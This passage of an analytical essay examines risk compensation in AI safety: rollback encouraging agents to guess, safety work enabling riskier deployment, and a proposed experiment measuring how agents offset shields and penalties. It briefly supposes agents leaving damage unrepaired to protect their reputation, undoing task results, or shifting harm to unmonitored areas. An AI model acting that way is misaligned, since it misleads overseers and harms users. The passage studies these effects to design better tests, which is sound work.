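In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) expect easy recovery to lead to offsetting. An agent that isn't sure what a user wants can ask or guess. Users tire of questions, so once a system can quietly reverse mistakes, a developer may let the agent guess more often. The developer gets a product that interrupts users less, but others may be harmed by the failed attempts.

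An example with invented numbers shows when this would be a problem. Suppose the chance that the agent has misread a request is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Asking causes the user 1 unit of inconvenience. A wrong guess causes 10 units without rollback and 2 with it. The figures below are average inconvenience per request.

| Situation | Agent asks if chance of error exceeds | Cost of wrong guesses | Cost of asking | Total |
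|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Rollback, developer counts every cost | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rollback, developer ignores reversed mistakes | Never asks | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, wrong guesses do five times as much harm as before, yet the user is better off because the agent interrupts less. Guessing more is a sensible response to easy recovery as long as the developer accounts for the remaining harm. If the developer ignores it, the user ends up slightly worse off than with no rollback.

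Bhatia and Neuman propose that every rollback should leave a permanent mark on the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses. Mistakes would then count against the agent even after they were reversed. But if the mark depends on the rollback, an agent that cares about its reputation has a reason to leave the damage unrepaired. Attaching the mark to the original mistake, whether or not anyone reverses it, would avoid that. Bhatia and Neuman call the whole effect a hypothesis and haven't measured it.

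A broader version of the argument concerns safety research as a whole. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of training models on human feedback. This makes them more reliable, and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. *Notes on risk compensation* models a company that chooses how capable a system to deploy, $C$, given the amount of safety work already done, $S$. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$, and the company maximises

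$$e^{-C/S}\,(C + k)$$

where $k$ is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The best choice is $C = S - k$, or zero if $S$ is below $k$.

Suppose $k$ is 1 and capabilities can't go above 3. At $S = 1$ the company deploys nothing and survival is certain. At $S = 2$ it deploys a system with $C = 1$, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. At $S = 4$ it deploys a system with the maximum $C = 3$, and the chance is 47%. The company can't raise capabilities any further, so more safety work then increases the chance of survival, to 69% at $S = 8$ and 90% at $S = 30$. Aeroplanes may have followed a similar path, since nobody would die in plane crashes if planes were still too dangerous to use.

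In this model, safety work backfires only while fear of a catastrophe restrains the company. One commenter on the post doubted that companies were showing any "meaningful restraint", which would leave them none to relax. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but expected more as systems became more dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could make them more careful.

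Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, reaches a similar conclusion for several competing companies. Rivalry can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because each company uses it to build a system more powerful than its rivals'. If the companies already build the most powerful systems they can, the breakthrough reduces risk. The group thinks an increase in total risk is possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice.

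*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a simulated race made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. If developers respond mainly to their position in the race, a safety measure that lowers the risk may change their choices less than the compensation argument assumes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also describe how organisations' incentives shift effort from safety to new features, because safety work costs money and delays projects. That can happen without anyone feeling better protected, so reduced safety effort isn't by itself evidence of risk compensation.

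Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that some safety work makes disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and safety measures let it become more powerful before it does, those measures make the failure worse. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous.

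One reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people, and that preventing harm, unlike causing it, takes precision. Another reply is that we could make failures less harmful, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent failures and make them less harmful, and that these could be worthwhile.

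The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose the damage equals the system's power when it fails. Without safety work, the system fails at a power of 10. With safety work, it would fail at 15, but only 60% of the time, so the expected damage is 9. Safety work that raises the failure point to 15 reduces expected damage if it prevents failure altogether more than a third of the time. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that power could grow far beyond 15. If the system would instead fail at 150, the safety work would have to prevent failure more than 93% of the time.

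In a LessWrong discussion of Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that the climbing analogy leaves out the proposal to pause AI development, which would keep the climber on the ground. Another noted that developers seem to rush ahead even without promising safety methods. If so, withholding safety work (the climber's chalk) won't stop them, and it is less clear that safety work makes the eventual failure worse. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests combining safety work with a cap on capabilities, which removes developers' freedom to compensate.

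### A test for offsetting

Developers can measure offsetting in learning agents more directly than anyone can in drivers. To test a shield, they could take twenty agents that have already learned caution and randomly assign ten to continue training with the shield and ten without it. They should randomise by agent rather than by run, because all of an agent's runs depend on the same policy. They would then freeze every policy and test it with the shield on and off. The table shows invented results, in harms per 1,000 tasks.

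| Further training | Covered harms, shield off | Covered harms, shield on | Other harms, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| With the shield | 76 | 19 | 26 |

If behaviour hadn't changed, the shield would have cut covered harms from 40 to 10. Agents trained with it cause 19, so the offset share is (19 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 30%. Researchers can measure the expected benefit by freezing the policy, whereas road engineers have to estimate it.

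The last column tests for displacement by measuring harms that the shield doesn't cover, which rise by 6. If these are as severe as the harms it does cover, agents have offset 15 of the expected reduction of 30, or 50%. If the shield failed, agents trained with it would cause almost twice as much harm as agents trained without it (first column), because they have learned to take more risks or have lost their earlier caution.

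Small tests give imprecise estimates. If harms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure runs from about −4% to 64% with 1,000 tasks in each cell, and from 19% to 41% with 10,000. Differences between agents would widen both intervals, so the test needs several agents in each group.

To measure offsetting under a side-effect penalty, researchers can randomly assign agents penalties of different strengths, including none, and track both the penalised harm and harms withheld from training. A comparison using a frozen policy wouldn't work, because the penalty acts only by changing behaviour and a frozen policy can't respond to it. If the penalised harm falls from 40 to 10 while the withheld harm rises from 20 to 32, the rise offsets 12/30, or 40%, of the improvement.

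To catch undoing, the test should keep running after the task ends and check that the result is still there. It should include tasks like the rescued vase and tasks like the front door. Recording both gross and net change would help reveal counterbalancing.

The researchers should also report how much the limit reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring the trade-off between safety and performance in conditions as close to real use as possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers report any effect on general capabilities with their safety results, since a method that makes systems more capable can add to the risk.

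Researchers testing language-model agents should separately vary whether a safeguard exists and whether the instructions mention it. Agents that take more risks whenever they read about a safeguard, even if none exists, are responding to the description, as a driver responds to feeling safe. If they take more risks only after training with a real but unmentioned safeguard, the change comes from the rewards.
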